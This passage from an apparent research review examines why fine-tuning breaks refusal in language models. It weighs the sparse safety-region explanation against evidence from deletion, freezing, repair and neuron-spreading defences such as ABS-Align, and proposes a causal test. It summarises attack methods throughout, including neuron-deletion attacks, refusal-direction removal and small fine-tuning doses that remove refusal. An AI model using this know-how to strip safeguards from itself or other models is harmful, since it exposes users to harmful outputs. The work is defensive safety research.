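Jungseob Lee and colleagues' patching amounts to the test in the second row for Llama's lower layers, and the model refused. Poppi and colleagues' copying experiment corresponds to the first row, but they copied weights chosen for their role in the attack. It would be worth running both tests on the weights that deletion identifies, along with hybrids that swap the same number of random weights, because mixing two models can itself do damage.

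### Whether there is only one explanation to find

Many different explanations may agree perfectly with a network's behaviour. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough to check every possible circuit, meaning every subset of neurons and connections that links the inputs to the output.

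The network contained 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. On average, each circuit had about 536 valid interpretations as a sequence of logic gates. A search in the opposite direction started with two candidate algorithms and looked for places where the network might implement them. It found that both algorithms fitted, in 159 ways altogether.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced this number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity, but the decline was no longer statistically significant after four gates.

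These counts probably overstate the disagreement, since some of the circuits may differ only by a connection that does nothing. Toy networks may also be a poor guide to language models, although Méloux and colleagues reasonably reply that someone would have to show why the problem disappears at scale. They also discuss a pragmatic view that accepts several explanations as long as each helps us predict and control the network.

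That position suits the fine-tuning question fairly well. Two explanations can imply the same behavior in the intact model but different behavior after fine-tuning on 50 examples. If one of them correctly predicts the effects of fine-tuning, that is a good reason to prefer it, even if neither is the unique description of the network.

### Standards from the safety literature

In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Zongmin Li and colleagues propose three criteria for a meaningful safety region, adapted from work on knowledge editing:

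- **Reliability:** changing or constraining the region changes how safely the model behaves.
- **Locality:** doing so leaves other abilities alone.
- **Convergent identifiability:** searches with different safety datasets find the same region, even when each dataset covers a different kind of harm.

They judge that earlier work had checked the first two criteria to some extent but not the third, which their own overlap tests then showed was lacking. The reliability criterion is too broad for the causal question, though, because it allows deletion, scaling and freezing during harmful fine-tuning as tests, and a region can pass one and fail another. For example, deleting the weights Wei and colleagues identified broke refusal, but freezing them barely protected it. None of the three criteria concerns size, so a region could meet all of them without showing whether smallness causes fragility.

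Jungseob Lee and colleagues propose five checks for defences that rely on localization, each of which comes from a failure in their own experiments.

| Check | Failure behind it |
|---|---|
| Test against an attacker who knows the defence | Refusal fell to zero under both layer freezing and a repair of the weights |
| Report the range in which the defence works | Freezing protected Llama from 5 harmful examples but not from 100 |
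| Measure refusal of harmless requests | One repair brought refusal of harmful requests to 98% but also refused 66% of harmless ones |
| Compare with a matched control | Shrinking the update matched a Safe LoRA-style projection against adaptive attacks |
| Give the defender a warning sign | A detector caught only 3 of 14 failed repairs on Llama |

The repair in the first row removes the two strongest directions from the fine-tuning update in each matrix. Across four models, it returned refusal to 0.76–1.00 after short attacks on the attention matrices, while removing two random directions never raised refusal above 0.26. The comparison is not quite fair, because the random directions carried less of the update. The damage seemed to lie in two directions per matrix.

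But after eight epochs of training instead of three, the repair recovered only 35% of Llama's original refusal rate. An attack that spread its update over more directions reduced the recovery to zero. So the concentration came largely from the training run, and an explanation that treated it as a fact about the model's safety would have been wrong.

### Five demands on an explanation

These standards were mostly designed for searches and defences. For an explanation of why fine-tuning breaks safety training, they suggest five demands:

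1. Name the contrast. "Why did refusal fail while mathematics survived?" and "Why did this model fail after 10 examples and that one after 100?" may have different answers.
2. Predict which data break refusal, and at what dose, before anyone runs the fine-tuning.
3. Survive freezing, by accounting for what happens when training cannot change the region.
4. Hold across models, including families that played no part in developing the explanation.
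5. Beat a matched control, such as a random region of the same size or an update of the same length.

The sparse-region account does best on the matched control, at least for the claim that refusal depends on the region. Yiran Zhao and colleagues' deletions and Weiwei Qi and colleagues' selective training both clearly beat random choices of the same size. But these controls don't test whether refusal would be sturdier if it depended on more weights.

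Sparsity can explain why deleting well-chosen weights removes refusal and spares most other abilities, but not why fine-tuning is so selective. Some general abilities also depend on very few weights. OLMo-1B can't predict text without a handful of "super weights", yet ordinary LoRA training on a science quiz raised its accuracy. Dependence on few weights is therefore not enough to make an ability fragile under fine-tuning.

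A satisfying explanation would have to predict which data weaken refusal and how many examples it takes, and sparsity predicts neither. A search for safety-critical weights before fine-tuning finds the same region whatever data are used later, so the region can't explain why fine-tuning Llama-2 on Dolly weakened refusal and fine-tuning it on ORCA hardly did. Adding the gradient of the new data would help, but much of the explanation would then come from the gradient. We also can't infer from a region covering 3% of the weights how many examples it would take to weaken refusal.

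The freezing experiments count against the overwriting version. Freezing mostly failed for Wei and colleagues, and the later successes involved milder damage or freezing many more weights. The bypass version is compatible with these failures, but its supporters still need to show that the safety-critical region keeps working in the damaged model.

Researchers have removed refusal in several model families by deleting small sets of weights or neurons, which supports the claim that refusal depends on them. The claim that this sparsity makes refusal fragile under fine-tuning has no comparable support, because nobody seems to have measured the relationship it predicts between the size of the set and the amount of fine-tuning needed to break refusal.

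### The test that the causal claim needs

To measure that relationship, researchers could train several versions of one base model that are equally capable and refuse equally often, but spread refusal over different numbers of weights. Let $s$ be the smallest share of weights whose deletion halves a version's refusal rate without reducing utility by more than an agreed amount, and let $n_{50}$ be the number of fine-tuning examples needed to halve that rate. The sparsity explanation predicts that $n_{50}$ rises with $s$, while elasticity predicts no change, provided that every version saw the same amount of safety data.

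Researchers should match the versions on their initial probabilities of refusal as well as their observed refusal rates, because a small difference in probability can make one version look much more robust to fine-tuning. Suppose one model refuses with probability 0.99 and another with probability 0.9999. On 100 harmful prompts, they would typically refuse 99 and 100 times, so the test would barely distinguish them. But their log-odds of refusing are 4.6 and 9.2. If each training example lowers the log-odds by 0.1, the first model reaches even odds after 46 examples and the second after 92. The second would look twice as robust, even if both relied on equally many weights.

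Training a model to spread refusal across more weights also involves extra safety training, which could itself raise $n_{50}$. A control model should therefore get the same examples and number of training steps, without the spreading. It would also help to measure $s$ with a search method that wasn't used in training, and to fine-tune on harmful and harmless data separately, since the two may break refusal in different ways.

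Spreading refusal across more of a model could make the model easier to break by fine-tuning, even if it becomes harder to break by deletion. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) applied Wei and colleagues' deletion procedure to four models before and after a treatment meant to make refusal sturdier. Deleting safety-critical neurons reduced refusal much less in the treated models, but it harmed ordinary accuracy more. This suggests that refusal had moved into components that ordinary tasks also use. Harmless fine-tuning is more likely to change those components.

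### Spreading safety over more neurons

ABS-Align, which Dashtbani and Dmitrienko introduced in *Addition by Subtraction*, comes closest to the required manipulation. They first identify safety neurons by comparing a model's activity on closely matched harmful and harmless prompts. Then they train the model to prefer safe replies while switching those neurons off in stages, starting with the most important, until the model has to refuse without any of them. Finally, they switch all the neurons back on, so that the model should have both the old mechanism and a new one.

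They tested the result by running two attacks that delete neurons, TwinBreak and NeuroStrike, and by removing the refusal direction. The scores below range from 0, for a refusal or a useless reply, to 1, for a fully harmful reply.

| Model | TwinBreak, before → after | NeuroStrike, before → after | Direction removed, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.71 → 0.23 | 0.50 → 0.05 | 0.80 → 0.08 |
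| Llama-3-8B | 0.81 → 0.11 | 0.84 → 0.03 | 0.75 → 0.05 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.74 → 0.33 | 0.79 → 0.37 | 0.57 → 0.30 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 0.79 → 0.13 | 0.89 → 0.44 | 0.70 → 0.09 |

ABS-Align uses the same search as the TwinBreak attack, so its improvement against NeuroStrike is the more convincing evidence that refusal no longer depends on one identifiable set of neurons. Tripling the number of TwinBreak rounds raised the scores only to 0.25–0.39. General ability changed little, and no model refused more than 4% of harmless but alarming-sounding requests.

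On Gemma, the same preference training lowered the TwinBreak score from 0.71 to 0.52 with no neurons switched off, and to 0.50 with random neurons switched off. Ordinary extra training therefore accounts for about 40% of the improvement, and targeting the safety neurons accounts for most of the rest. The treated models also became much better at resisting ordinary jailbreak prompts, which don't switch off any neurons. ABS-Align may therefore have made refusal stronger as well as more widely distributed, and a test of sparsity needs to separate these two effects.

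Dashtbani and Dmitrienko measured resistance to deletion, direction removal and jailbreak prompts, but not to fine-tuning, which they explicitly exclude from their threat model. They also say they did not directly measure how densely safety is distributed in the finished models. So ABS-Align probably changes the right variable, but its evaluation doesn't test whether safety survives fine-tuning, which is the outcome the sparsity explanation is about.

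Other attempts to spread safety have the same limitation or a different confound. In *No Single Neuron of Failure*, Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026) keep the 8,000 most important refusal neurons switched off throughout training and randomly switch off 15% of the others at each step. They too measure resistance to pruning. Under their strongest pruning attack, Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful replies to 89% of prompts before this training and 3% after it, while ordinary safety training lowered the rate only to 78%. The added benefit of spreading evidently depends on the model, since on the 3B Llama model ordinary safety training lowered the rate from 56% to 7%, and spreading lowered it to 2%.

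*NeuronGuard* does involve fine-tuning, but it can't isolate the effect of spreading safety across neurons. While a developer trains the model on a new task, the method repeatedly finds the current safety neurons, switches them off and rewards refusal without them. Because this training keeps rewarding refusal, a good result wouldn't show that widely spread safety survives later training that doesn't. *NeuronGuard* is designed to resist jailbreak prompts and neuron deletion in the finished model.

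### Predicting fragility before fine-tuning

Dongyub Jude Lee, Jungseob Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Skin-Deep*, did measure resistance to fine-tuning. They wanted a score that predicts it from the unmodified model's activations. In each layer $\ell$ they look for the direction $v_\ell$ along which activations vary much more in the safety-trained model than in its base model. Then they calculate

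$$\text{GFS}=\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\frac{\ell}{L}\,|d_\ell|\,\bigl(1-|\cos(v_\ell,r_\ell)|\bigr)$$

Here $d_\ell$ measures how far apart harmful and harmless prompts lie along $v_\ell$, and $r_\ell$ is the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues' method finds. A high Geometric Fragility Score means the model strongly separates the two kinds of prompts in late layers along directions other than the refusal direction.

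They then trained seven models with LoRA on 5 to 200 harmless Alpaca examples and counted harmful replies to 50 test prompts. After 200 examples, every model except Gemma-2-9B complied with all 50 prompts. Gemma, which was safe to begin with, complied with 68% on average over three runs.

This is weak evidence for the score. Five of the seven models were safe at the start, so a score with no predictive value would have picked the most robust one a fifth of the time. The other four all ended at 100% compliance, so we can't check whether the score ranks them correctly. Gemma also reached full compliance at some of the smaller doses. Dongyub Jude Lee and colleagues describe the result as an association at one endpoint, not a calibrated forecast.

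The result doesn't support the sparsity explanation either. The study compared existing models without varying how widely safety was spread within them, and the score doesn't measure that spread. If anything, the result is evidence against the explanation. A model whose main safety-trained direction coincides with the refusal direction gets a low fragility score, but the low-rank account predicts that relying so heavily on one direction should make it fragile. Gemma's score was low partly because its directions overlapped most with the refusal direction.

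The doses also conflict with earlier findings. In this study, Qwen2.5-7B complied with every harmful prompt after LoRA training on 200 Alpaca examples, but Guo and colleagues measured an attack success rate of only 9.1% after 5,000. The training settings, prompts and scorers differed. Until researchers know which of these differences matters, a predicted dose is of little use without a full description of the training and the test.

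Much of the material needed for the sparsity test already exists. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko trained three versions of Gemma-2-2B on the same preference data, one with safety neurons switched off, one with random neurons switched off, and one with no neurons switched off. If the versions can be matched on how often they initially refuse, fine-tuning all three on increasing numbers of harmful and harmless examples would show whether the version that best withstands deletion also keeps refusing longest.
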